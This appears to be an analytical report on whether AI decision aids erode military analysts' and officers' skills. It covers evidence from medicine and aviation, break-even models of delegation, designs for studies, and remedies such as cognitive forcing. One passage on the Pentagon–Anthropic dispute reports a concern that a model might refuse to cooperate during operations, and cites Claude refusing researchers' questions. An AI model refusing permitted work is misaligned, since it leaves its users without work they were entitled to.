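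In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable, after an analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. In 2022 it issued broader guidance that also covers monitoring and managing the automation. The wider scope fits Casner's results, because a pilot who steers by hand but leaves the navigating to a map display gets little practice at keeping track of where the aircraft is.

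### Calculators, computers and satellite navigation

Earlier tools often did not cause the harm people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 studies, which found that using calculators in school improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. They regard this as the largest body of evidence on the question and say it counts against a general decline.

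It is good evidence against the idea that using machines makes people less intelligent overall, but much weaker evidence about whether someone keeps a particular skill that a machine has taken over. A retired analyst might stay mentally sharp by using a computer every day and still forget how to judge an informant. Cause and effect may also run the other way in the study of older adults, because people whose memory is failing tend to give up complicated devices.

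The calculator research is more relevant. In the later of the two meta-analyses, Ellington (2003) found clear gains when pupils had calculators in the test. Results were mixed when they did not, but showed no overall harm to pupils' skills. This is encouraging, though teachers usually taught pupils the arithmetic as well, and a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate.

The evidence on satellite navigation is less reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users had worse spatial memory, and theirs declined faster over three years. This correlation doesn't establish that navigation software caused the decline. But spatial memory is the skill that the software replaces, and the pilots had similar trouble keeping track of their position.

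Margondai and colleagues suggest that language models could break the reassuring pattern because they also compose the user's thoughts, whereas earlier tools took over only storage and calculation. They call this a hypothesis with limited support. If it is correct, an analyst who edits AI drafts would be handing over more of the work than a pupil who uses a calculator, since the pupil still decides which sums to do.

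### How much of this carries over to military work?

Whether experienced professionals lose skill depends on how often they still practise without the tool, how soon they learn whether they were right, and what kind of judgement their work requires.

| Work | Practice without the tool | When people learn the result | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy at the Polish centres | Nearly half of examinations | Days for a growth they remove, often never for one they miss | Spotting something visible |
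| Flying an airliner | Short stretches of most flights | Seconds | Hand control and a mental picture of the flight |
| Searching images with a launcher detector | Possibly none | Days or weeks for a vehicle that forces strike, often never for one the analyst dismisses | Spotting something visible |
| Estimating an enemy's intentions | Depends on who writes the first draft | Weeks, or never | Weighing incomplete and possibly false evidence |

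The colonoscopy studies apply best to analysts who search images. Endoscopists and image analysts both look for things that are visible but easy to overlook, and both get more feedback on what they find than on what they miss. A laboratory examines the growths that an endoscopist removes, but an endoscopist who misses one may never find out.

The two jobs differ much more in how much practice they provide. Endoscopists find an adenoma in roughly one examination in four, so they keep seeing what they are looking for even on days without AI. An analyst might go weeks without seeing a real launcher, and if the software marks every image, the analyst never searches one unaided. If skills fade through disuse, analysts could lose more than the endoscopists did. Analysts' targets also change in a way that bowel growths do not. An analyst who has relied on the software for two years might remember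 how to find launchers under the netting the enemy used back then, but not know how to find them under the netting it uses now.

If the Polish doctors had instead picked up a habit of waiting for the boxes, analysts could recover quickly, as the Norwegian results would suggest. But a headquarters cannot choose when its network fails, and a dip in performance of only a few days could last for a whole battle, even if it might make no difference to a hospital's yearly figures.

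The pilots are a better comparison for commanders and their staffs. An officer who must maintain a running estimate after the map display fails has much the same problem as a pilot who loses one. However, instruments or a controller can confirm the pilot's position within minutes, while an officer who has lost track of what the enemy is doing may not discover it for weeks. Others would therefore have more trouble noticing that the officer's skill had faded, though it would not necessarily fade faster.

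None of these studies tested whether people lose the ability to weigh doubtful sources or rival explanations. It is also unclear how readily experts hand such work over to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. Doctors with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The doctors evidently made little use of advice that was better than their own reasoning. If analysts treat a model's estimates the same way, they will get little help from it, but they will keep practising their own judgement. Newer models, and software that gives analysts a finished draft unprompted, may be harder to ignore.

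## How can skill loss be told from productive delegation?

An endoscopist who finds fewer growths without AI than before has lost some skill, but patients may still be better off if the AI is almost always on. The same could be true of analysts. An armed force can have skill loss and productive delegation at the same time. To tell whether delegation does more good than harm, the force has to know how much skill its people have lost, how much the AI helps while it is working, and how often people will have to manage without it.

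### When a loss of skill is worth accepting

Take analysts who classify vehicles correctly with probability $u_0$ before they get the software. With the software they are right with probability $a$, and after years of using it they are right with probability $u_1$ when they work alone. Let $q$ be the share of decisions they have to make without it. Their average accuracy is then $(1-q)a + qu_1$, whereas without ever adopting the software it would have stayed at $u_0$. Delegation pays if the average is higher than $u_0$, which is the same as

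$$(1-q)(a-u_0) > q(u_0-u_1).$$

The left side is how much the AI improves the decisions people make with it, and the right side is how much the lost skill worsens the decisions they make alone.

If $a$ is 90 percent, $u_0$ is 80 percent and $u_1$ is 70 percent, analysts gain ten percentage points with the AI and lose ten without it. Delegation is therefore worthwhile as long as they make fewer than half of their decisions alone. But a network is more likely to fail during an attack than at other times, so the decisions people make alone may matter more. If those decisions matter ten times as much, the right side is ten times as large, and delegation is worthwhile only while $q$ is below one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

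Delegation can reduce total errors and still cause a loss of skill worth preventing. If $q$ is 5 percent, these analysts make about 110 errors in 1,000 decisions. They would have made 200 if they had never had the software, and 105 if they had used it and kept their skill. Whether it is worth keeping everyone in practice to avoid those five extra errors depends on what the errors are.

The formula measures accuracy but not volume, and software that lets a cell examine ten times as many images may be valuable even if it makes nobody more accurate. It also averages over time, so it treats fifty extra errors spread over a year, which are a nuisance, the same as fifty in the three days after a network fails, which could lose a battle. The cases people face alone may also be unusually hard, as Bainbridge warned, so $u_0$ and $u_1$ should come from tests on that kind of case.

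For recruits, $u_0$ has to be the skill they would have reached if they had trained without the software, because they had no earlier skill to measure. The only way to estimate it is to compare them with recruits who did train without the software.

### Assisted accuracy depends on skill too

The user's skill matters even when the AI is on, because a skilled user catches some of its mistakes. So $a$, which has been fixed so far, should vary with skill. Suppose the aid is right 88 percent of the time. A user who catches half of its errors raises the combined accuracy to 94 percent, while one who catches a tenth raises it only to 89.2 percent. If users decline from the first level to the second, errors rise from 6 to 10.8 in every 100 decisions. The force might not notice, because accuracy is still higher than the aid's alone or the 80 percent its analysts managed before.

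These figures ignore the times when a user rejects good advice. If the aid is right with probability $m$, the user catches a share $s$ of its errors and wrongly overrides a share $f$ of its correct answers, then

$$a = m(1-f) + (1-m)s.$$

A user who catches half of the errors but also overrides 5 percent of the correct answers reaches 89.6 percent accuracy, hardly better than the user who catches a tenth of the errors and never overrides a correct answer. If the first user's $f$ rises above about 7 percent, the result is less accurate than the aid alone. This could happen in practice, since Margondai and colleagues conclude from experiments that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Most of those experiments, however, used simpler software than current language models.

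The worse an AI aid performs, the more its user's skill at catching errors matters. If an enemy's decoys cut the aid's accuracy from 88 to 60 percent, a user who still catches half of its errors is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a user who catches a tenth. The gap between them is 16 points, up from 4.8 before the decoys. A force that tests its assisted analysts only in normal conditions will therefore underestimate the effect of lost skill.

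But a user who catches fewer errors may have become complacent rather than less skilled. Complacency and skill loss have the same effect on $a$, so the force can't tell them apart by measuring assisted accuracy alone.

### How often would people have to work alone?

In peacetime, $q$ may be close to zero, apart from a few outages and exercises. In war, several things could raise it, and none is easy to forecast.

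Jamming can cut a forward headquarters off from distant servers. Software on a local computer would keep working, but its data would soon be out of date. If decisions matter ten times as much during an outage, delegation stops being worthwhile once outages pass the break-even point of 9 percent, which is 2.7 days in a 30-day campaign if decisions arrive at an even rate.

A cyberattack could shut the system down or leave it running on altered data. Officers who can't tell whether the data has been altered may switch off software that is working properly. An enemy could therefore raise $q$ just by convincing them that it had broken into the network.

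Deception of the kind described above leaves $q$ unchanged, because the software is still running and in use, and its availability record looks excellent. The damage comes through $a$, so planners who count only hours of lost service will miss it.

Nobody knows $q$ in advance, so a force would do better to calculate the break-even value and ask whether $q$ could exceed it in a plausible war. It should also ask how long each outage would last. People who can regain their skill in two days would be little affected by a month without the software, but they might never recover in time if it failed for a few hours at the start of each attack.

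### When the Pentagon dropped a supplier

A force can also lose an AI system through a contract dispute. In early 2026, Anthropic, whose Claude models were part of Maven, fell out with the Pentagon over terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The campaign against Iran began on February 28, so the Pentagon was trying to remove the models during a war in which it was using them.

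The removal took longer than Hegseth had intended. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the deadline slipped from August 27 to September 2 and then to September 29. A March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and CBS News reported that it allowed exceptions only for mission-critical activities.

Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying on September 10 that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". On October 5 an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including for intelligence and for operations against Iran, and several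 sources said it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael had reason to present the change as quick and easy, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

The legal dispute continues. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld another, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear that case, and the request was still pending on November 20, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply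 Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on November 20 that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which leaves open whether it uses Claude for anything else.

The appeals court's reasoning is relevant to $q$. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's concern that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. When a model refuses a request, the user has to do the task without it, even if the network is working and the supplier is still under contract.

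The withdrawal probably raised $q$ very little, because users moved to other models. Michael told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision and gave no accuracy figures, but nobody has described analysts going back to manual work.

Users may have lost their knowledge of one model's mistakes. An analyst might have learned over a year that a model often misread dates, and so checked every date. A replacement model might get dates right but confuse the names of units. Even if the two models were equally accurate, the analyst would catch fewer errors, and $a$ would fall, until they learned the new pattern. Lauren Kahn told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play". She was talking about the software, but the point may also apply to its users.

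Michael has called it a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Using several models protects a force if it loses one supplier, but not if a jammed network cuts off all of them. Users also have to learn to recognize more kinds of error.

### A study that could separate the two

When the Pentagon changed models, it could have tested analysts in a gap between the two to see what they can do alone. No such test appears in the published accounts. A study designed for this purpose would have to start before people got the software.

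A baseline test alone isn't enough to show skill loss, because conditions can change between tests, as the patients did in the Polish colonoscopy study. Analysts' scores could fall, for example, because the enemy bought better camouflage in the year the software arrived. Researchers therefore also need a comparison group that faces the same conditions without the software.

One fair way to create a comparison group is to draw lots for who gets the software first. If 40 intelligence sections are due to receive it, ten could get it now and ten more every six months, and researchers could compare the sections that have it with those still waiting. If better camouflage had made the work harder for everyone, both groups' scores would fall, and researchers would attribute only the difference between them to the software. Drawing lots by section makes more sense than drawing them by person, because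 colleagues who sit together would share what was on their screens.

The last ten sections would wait 18 months, and after that no section without the software would be left for comparison. To learn about three years of use, the force would have to keep some sections waiting for three years. A commander who believes the software saves lives may refuse to withhold it, and that is probably the main obstacle to the study. It is also too late to get a baseline for the more than 100,000 people who already use Maven, but they could still take part in a study of the next tool, such as a language model that drafts assessments on the secret network.

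Everyone would take an unaided test every six months, using old cases they had not seen, with known outcomes. The test should count towards something they care about, such as promotion. But the tests also give practice. Someone who works through 20 cases alone twice a year may keep a skill that untested colleagues lose, and the study would then make the software look safer than it is. To check for this, the researchers could give half of each group only the first and last tests.

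The researchers would also test people with the software on, after planting errors in its advice. The West Point aircraft task did this, but a better test would use an error rate close to the real one. The test would have to use old cases or exercises, because a planted error in a live target list could get someone killed.

If the unaided score fell, analysts would take a relearning test. They would practise without the software for a few days, with feedback, and then be tested again. Analysts who returned to their old level after an afternoon had become rusty, while those who needed months had lost something closer to the skill itself. The test would also show how long recovery takes, which the ten-minute experiments with fractions could not, and commanders could compare that time with the likely length of an outage.

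Tests for skill loss need separate groups for veterans and recruits, because veterans may lose skills that recruits may never acquire. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, treats these as separate failures, deskilling and never-skilling, with different causes. It adds a third, *mis-skilling*, which means acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning. For example, a recruit might learn from the detector's boxes that any long vehicle under a tarpaulin is a launcher. The recruit would find launchers quickly and confidently, but would also report many grain trucks as launchers.

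Averaging recruits and veterans together could hide differences in how the software affects them. If recruits who used it ended up ten points behind other recruits while veterans lost nothing, a sample with equal numbers of recruits and veterans would show a five-point gap, which would be wrong for both groups. The researchers also have to follow the same people throughout, so that they don't mistake the departure of good analysts for a loss of skill.

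### What to measure

Counting how many launchers people find isn't enough, because someone can find more simply by calling more things launchers. *Detection sensitivity* measures how well a person tells launchers from other vehicles, whatever their readiness to raise the alarm. Let $H$ be the share of launchers an analyst reports and $F$ the share of harmless vehicles the analyst wrongly reports as launchers. Then

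$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle.

An analyst who correctly reports 80 percent of launchers and mistakes 10 percent of harmless vehicles for launchers has a $d'$, a measure of the ability to tell the two apart, of 2.12. Suppose after two years with the software, the same analyst reports 70 percent of launchers when working alone. If false alarms have fallen to 5 percent, $d'$ is 2.17, so the analyst has become more cautious but can tell the vehicles apart as well as before. If false alarms are still at 10 percent, $d'$ is 1.81, which is a real loss of skill. A force might be unhappy with either result, but it could correct the caution by changing the analyst's instructions.

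For estimates of what an enemy will do, the researchers need to measure *probability calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. A common score that reflects calibration is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On events that happen 70 percent of the time, an analyst who always says 70 percent scores 0.21, while an overconfident one who always says 90 percent scores 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50 percent.

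The test should also show whether analysts give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, because calibration alone takes little skill. An analyst who knows that brigades attack in three cases out of ten and says 30 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help a commander who wants to know whether a particular brigade will attack.

With the software on, researchers need to record both $s$, the share of its errors that the user catches, and $f$, the share of its correct answers that the user wrongly overrides. Analysts who had just heard a lecture about the dangers of AI might catch many more errors because they had become suspicious of everything, and researchers could detect this only from a rise in $f$.

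### What each explanation predicts

The table compares people who use the software with similar people who do not.

| What has happened | Unaided test | Errors planted in the advice | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans have lost skill | Users fall behind, even when the score counts | Users catch fewer, even when told to check every case | Users recover slowly |
| Veterans are rusty | Users fall behind | Users catch fewer at first | Users recover within hours or days of practice |
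| Users have stopped trying | Users fall behind only when the score doesn't count | Users catch more once the score counts | Users recover at once, without practice |
| Users trust the AI too much | No difference | Users catch fewer, and do better when told to check every case | No difference |
| Recruits have failed to learn | Recruits with the software improve less than those without | They catch fewer, even when told to check every case | They need about as long as beginners |
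| The cases have become harder | Both groups fall equally | Both groups may catch fewer | No difference between the groups |

Productive delegation has no row in the table because it is compatible with every row. It predicts only that, at the values of $q$ the force expects, the gain in assisted accuracy when the advice contains realistic errors outweighs any loss of unaided accuracy. Delegation could therefore be productive even if veterans permanently lost skill. It could also be unproductive without any skill loss, if overriding good advice made veterans less accurate with assistance than they had been alone.

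Real results would probably be mixed, because an analyst might be slightly rusty, slightly bored and somewhat too trusting, and the study could estimate each effect only roughly. The incentive, the instruction to check and the relearning test help separate these effects because each should change some results and not others. If a cash prize restored half the missing points and three days of practice restored the rest, there would be little reason to think the skill had gone.

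### How many analysts would it take?

A study can miss a real fall in accuracy by bad luck, or find one that isn't there. Researchers conventionally accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance, called *power*, of detecting a real one. If the two groups' true accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is roughly

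$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

To detect a fall from 80 to 75 percent, each group needs about 1,090 judgements.

Recruiting 55 analysts per group to judge 20 images each would be easier than recruiting a new analyst for every judgement, but their judgements would not be independent. A good analyst tends to be right repeatedly, so an analyst's twentieth judgement adds less information than one from somebody new. If any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the number required rises by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$. Each group then needs about 3,160 judgements, or 158 analysts with 20 each.

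Longer tests would help only a little. Even if each analyst were tested on 100 images, the study would still need 119 analysts per group. The size of the fall matters much more. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent would take only about 42 analysts per group.

Assigning whole sections by lot again raises the number of people needed, because colleagues share a boss and a way of working. If sections have ten analysts and the correlation between two colleagues' judgements is only 0.02, each group needs about 354 people instead of 158. The baseline test lowers the number because it shows who was good to begin with. If people's ability was otherwise stable and individuals could be assigned by lot, adjusting for the baseline might reduce the number needed per group from 158 to about 83.

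Testing whether users catch fewer errors requires many analysts. If the software makes errors at a realistic rate of one in ten, a test of 20 cases contains only two errors. To detect a fall in the share caught from 50 to 40 percent, each group would need about 210 analysts, even if the correlation between a person's responses to the two errors were only 0.1. Researchers could use fewer analysts by planting more errors, but then people would learn to distrust the software.

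Studying veterans and recruits separately doubles the total to about 630 people, or perhaps 1,400 if the researchers assign whole sections by lot instead of individuals. That is still a small number for a force with 100,000 people on one system. A longer study would need more people, because some would change posts or leave before the end.

The delegation formula gives the smallest fall in unaided accuracy that the study should be able to detect. Suppose the AI adds ten points to accuracy, and a decision made without it matters ten times as much as one made with it. If people make 5 percent of their decisions alone, delegation is a net benefit unless their unaided accuracy falls by more than 19 points, which a study with a few dozen analysts would probably detect. If they make 20 percent alone, a fall of 4 points cancels the gain. Detecting a fall that small takes about 240 analysts per group,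 before allowing for the grouping of analysts into sections.

A force could therefore conclude little from a result of "no significant fall" alone. If the confidence interval ran from a gain of two points to a loss of eight, a force that expected few outages could safely keep delegating, but one that expected many would still not know whether delegation was worthwhile.

### Why logs, self-reports and faster work can't answer the question

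Maven and GenAI.mil presumably record who used them and when. Studying those records would be much cheaper than testing hundreds of analysts, but they can't show what people would do without the software because they only cover its use.

Override rates are also ambiguous about $a$. Analysts might override 10 percent of the software's recommendations one year and 5 percent the next. If the software's error rate also fell from 10 to 5 percent, they may be trusting it exactly as much as they should. If the error rate stayed at 10 percent, they are letting at least half of the errors through. To tell which is happening, someone has to establish the right answers independently, because the log doesn't contain them.

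Heavy use of AI isn't evidence of dependence on it. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Everyone on that team will appear in the logs as a user, including anyone who writes the whole product first and ignores what the chatbot adds. Suppliers may know even less about how their tools are used than the logs would show. Defense One reports that Anthropic officials learned only afterwards that the military had used their tools to plan a raid into Venezuela in January 2026.

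People's own reports are also a poor guide to whether they have kept their skills. In one study cited by Tsim and colleagues, 157 first-year medical students examined simulated patients, and between 95 and 98 percent overestimated how well they had done. In another, with 80 teams, teachers rated the students' diagnostic accuracy at between 23 and 74 percent, while the students' confidence ranged from 71 to 86 percent. These were beginners, and experienced people may judge their own skills more accurately.

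If the bias were steady, researchers could still measure change by asking the same people every year, but AI seems to alter the bias as well. Tsim and colleagues describe an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than no explanation did, and the students' confidence stopped tracking whether they were right. They also cite work in which people caught fewer AI errors as they relied on AI more, but were no less confident. Analysts whose skill was fading might therefore report the same confidence every year.

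Faster work is the easiest benefit to demonstrate and the one officials mention most. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. If that estimate is right, the speed may be all that matters for routine paperwork. But the official was comparing one set of tools with another and didn't mention the quality of the work. Some of the time saved could also be time the official used to spend checking. Margondai and colleagues make a similar objection to claims that models do professional tasks about a hundred times faster than people, because those claims leave out the time people spend specifying the task and checking the result.

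Analysts can also get faster either because they have become very good at spotting the software's mistakes or because they have stopped looking for them. If one analyst of each kind finished the same number of cases, a section chief who saw only that number would have no reason to test either of them.

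## What keeps judgement sharp, and does it work?

People adopt fewer of an AI's mistakes when they must think for themselves before accepting its advice. This remedy has the best experimental support. Others include explaining the advice, training people on the system's failures, holding exercises with the AI switched off, and having a separate team work without it. The experiments on these remedies measured errors within a single session, so none shows that a remedy preserves skill for months or years.

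### Thinking before accepting

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, or designing software to interrupt quick decisions and make users think. The study showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. In some rounds people saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. In others they had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

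When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time if they saw its advice immediately, 27 percent with cognitive forcing, and 49 percent with no AI. Cognitive forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Across all the questions, though, forcing made almost no difference. People were right 57 percent of the time with it and 56 percent without it, compared with 42 percent for people who had no AI. If forcing helped when the advice was wrong but barely changed the overall result, it must have hurt when the advice was right. Calculated from the averages, accuracy on those questions fell from about 72 percent without forcing to 67 percent with it. That would be a good trade for a strike list, where accepting a bad recommendation can be much worse than rejecting a good one, but not for routine paperwork.

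The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that recording an answer first works better than a 30-second wait. They do take very different amounts of time. For an analyst with 200 recommendations a week, a 30-second wait on each would take 100 minutes. Reading every image for five minutes before seeing the advice would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save. Even the 30-second wait would take up over 40 percent of the 72 seconds per decision that the Army's targeting goal implies.

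Recording a first answer doesn't stop people from abandoning it. Holbrook's participants gave their answers before the robot spoke, and still changed them in most cases where it disagreed. But recorded answers do show how good the analyst's own judgement is. The software could hide its advice on 20 of each week's 200 recommendations, chosen at random, until the analyst had answered. This would also take 100 minutes a week, and would produce about 520 independent judgements in six months. The routine might keep the analyst in practice too, but Buçinca and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it would, because they never tested people later without the AI.

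Users may not welcome these safeguards. The more people trusted and liked a version of the software, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A force that chose its software by user preference could end up removing the safeguards.

Answering first is also harder to arrange when the AI writes a whole draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested 214 people on writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan as well as a draft. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load, though participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no help, or even harmful.

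The question about assumptions might reveal omissions that a sentence-by-sentence check misses. An analyst who had to say what a summary of 40 reports assumes might notice that it covers only units that had moved, and then look for the field hospital.

### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can make it worthwhile to check the answers of software that is nearly always right. In the earlier example of software that is right 99 percent of the time, a check took the analyst five minutes and saved only 1.2 minutes on average. If the software opened the original image at the right spot, with last week's image beside it, the check might take one minute, which is less than it saves.

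A confidence display can help by showing analysts which recommendations to check. The 200 recommendations from this software contain two errors on average. If the display marks ten as doubtful and one of the errors is among them, an analyst can find that error with 50 minutes of checking. Finding both errors would mean checking all 200, which would take 1,000 minutes. The display fails if the software gives high confidence to a wrong recommendation, as it might when an enemy introduces a new decoy.

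People don't necessarily use such help. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistake was always failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could spot the missing one by comparing the list with the photograph. When they saw the list and the advice immediately, they still followed the wrong advice about the ingredient 64 percent of the time. A message giving the AI's confidence, which appeared only when it was unsure, made no significant difference.

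Every version with advice also included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations made over-reliance worse. Buçinca and colleagues cite other research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. Fuller information made the Israeli personnel more thoughtful, but not necessarily better at catching errors.

### Learning how the system fails

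Another remedy is to teach people how their system fails, including how to recognise the kind of false alarm that misled the Patriot crew. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompting doctors as they made a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias did.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives people little to look for. Three staff officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute, give more useful examples from an exercise in which they planned with AI. Their tools got unit names wrong, reversed the order of phase lines (lines on a map that coordinate an advance), invented control measures that weren't in the original order, and misjudged travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers say section chiefs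 caught these errors because they refused to treat the AI's output as already checked. The officers could list only the errors that somebody caught, so their account doesn't show how many went unnoticed.

An instructor could plant the same errors in a practice order and tell students immediately afterwards which ones they had missed. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers about twice as often when they received feedback and money, so feedback might work better than a lecture. The instructor would also have to count how many correct entries the students changed, and revise the course whenever a new model with different weaknesses arrived.

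### Exercises with the AI switched off

The same brigade took its AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana in April 2026 for a realistic simulated battle against an opposing force. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said his soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it" (quoted in Siegel, *The Army Builds an AI-Enabled “Drone Contact” Layer for Combat*). His staff officers advise other brigades to assume that connections will fail and to rehearse planning without the tools. Neither account reports how well the brigade planned without them, and no force appears to have published before-and-after scores from exercises of this kind.

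The brigade's planners still did one important task without AI: they developed courses of action themselves, standing at a map. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), Bell's reason was that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. His staff officers call the division of labour correct in principle, because commanders and their staffs should do the conceptual work. Both reasons support the same practice for now, but if Bell's is the deciding one, planners will stop building plans by hand as soon as a model gets good at terrain, whether or not anyone has considered what they will lose.

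The exercise also gives some support to the hope that AI frees people to think. Bell said that faster orders left more time for war-gaming, and that battalions had their own orders ready 72 hours early and could rehearse. By his account, the time saved went into judgement rather than into more targets. This is a commander's impression, since the brigade had no comparison group.

Switching the tools off would also leave the brigade's intelligence section with more reports than it could easily read. AI processed more than 25,000 drone reports in ten days, about 2,500 a day. Reading a day's reports at one minute each would take almost 42 hours, which two people working around the clock could barely manage. A staff without AI would therefore have to practise choosing which reports to ignore, as well as analysing the ones it reads.

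Regular practice without AI adds errors even if it fully preserves analysts' skill. The analysts in the earlier example worked without AI on 5 percent of decisions, and made about 110 errors per 1,000 decisions once their unaided accuracy had faded from 80 to 70 percent. If switching the AI off for another 5 percent of decisions kept them at 80 percent, they would still make about 110 errors, because they would make five fewer during outages but five more during practice than if they had used the AI.

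Practising without AI on live cases could still be worth the extra errors, since an error during an attack may matter far more than one on a quiet day. Practising on old cases would avoid those errors but take about one working day in twenty. Nobody knows whether that is the right amount. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations without AI and their detection rate still fell, so how people practise may matter more than how much they practise.

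What people practise matters as well. Pilots who fly by hand with the map display on get little practice at navigating, and a staff that types its own orders in an exercise might get no better at judging an informant. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) suggests that commanders first draw a "competence line" between tasks they can leave to machines, those that people and machines should share, and those that soldiers must be able to do alone, then train and assess soldiers accordingly. The proposal has no results so far, but a unit can't practise everything, so it has to make some choice of this kind.

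### A second team that works without the tool

A commander could have a separate team reach its own view without AI. Suppose the AI-assisted team is right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the other team is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The teams will disagree in about 26 of every 100 cases, including about eight of the ten that the assisted team gets wrong. When they agree, they will be right about 97 percent of the time.

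The commander benefits from the second team only by looking harder at the disagreements. The assisted team is right in 18 of the 26, so a commander who always sided with it would usually be right but would waste the second team's work. The second team also has to read the original reports, because if it works from the same AI summary, it will miss the field hospital too.

In June 2025, military students at a three-week exercise in Norway worked in three teams on the same scenario. According to the Swedish Defence University (2025), one team used standard NATO planning without AI, another used the same method with AI, and the third used a different method with AI. The university reports that AI brought benefits such as more creativity and less mental workload. The exercise compared planning methods, so we can't tell from it whether a team without AI would catch the errors of a team with it.

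The biggest obstacle is finding the people. An experiment in Small Wars Journal compared a staff of 14 students with a team of two who had AI. The conclusion was that AI speeds up mission analysis, especially text-heavy work, but that people have to check that its output is realistic and make the final judgement. A force that cut its staffs from 14 to two because of such results would have nobody left to form a second team. It could instead keep a few people for the most important assessments and rotate everyone through that job. This would give everyone some practice without AI, but how much skill it would preserve is unknown.

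### Should officers learn to work without AI first?

Military colleges have to decide how much unaided work to require, and two American professors disagree strongly about this. In *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom*, James Lacey (2025) describes letting students at the Marine Corps War College use AI without restriction. He argues that they will use it anyway, that it will do most of the writing in their later careers, and that it can sharpen their thinking by challenging assumptions. He decided to stop assessing their writing. Students would instead hand in their prompts so that he could follow their reasoning, and he would teach them in groups of seven or eight, small enough to show who had not mastered the material.

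Matthew Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University, also wants officers to learn to use AI. But in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom* (War on the Rocks, 2025), he says they must show they can read, write, do research and reason without it. He compares this to learning basic arithmetic before using a calculator. He recalls that students at the Army War College readily challenged one another but were oddly deferential to AI on controversial questions. He proposes regular checks without AI throughout the year, including written tests, discussions and oral exams.

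Lacey replied in *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that war college students are around 40 and have spent almost their entire careers without AI. He says they can already read and write, and know that AI makes things up. Several of his students told him that it deepened their thinking. By his account, a Harvard study also found that physics students with AI tutors learned the material in half the time and retained twice as much. Woessner answered in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education* (2026) that colleges must still make sure AI does not replace students' own progress in reading, writing and critical thinking.

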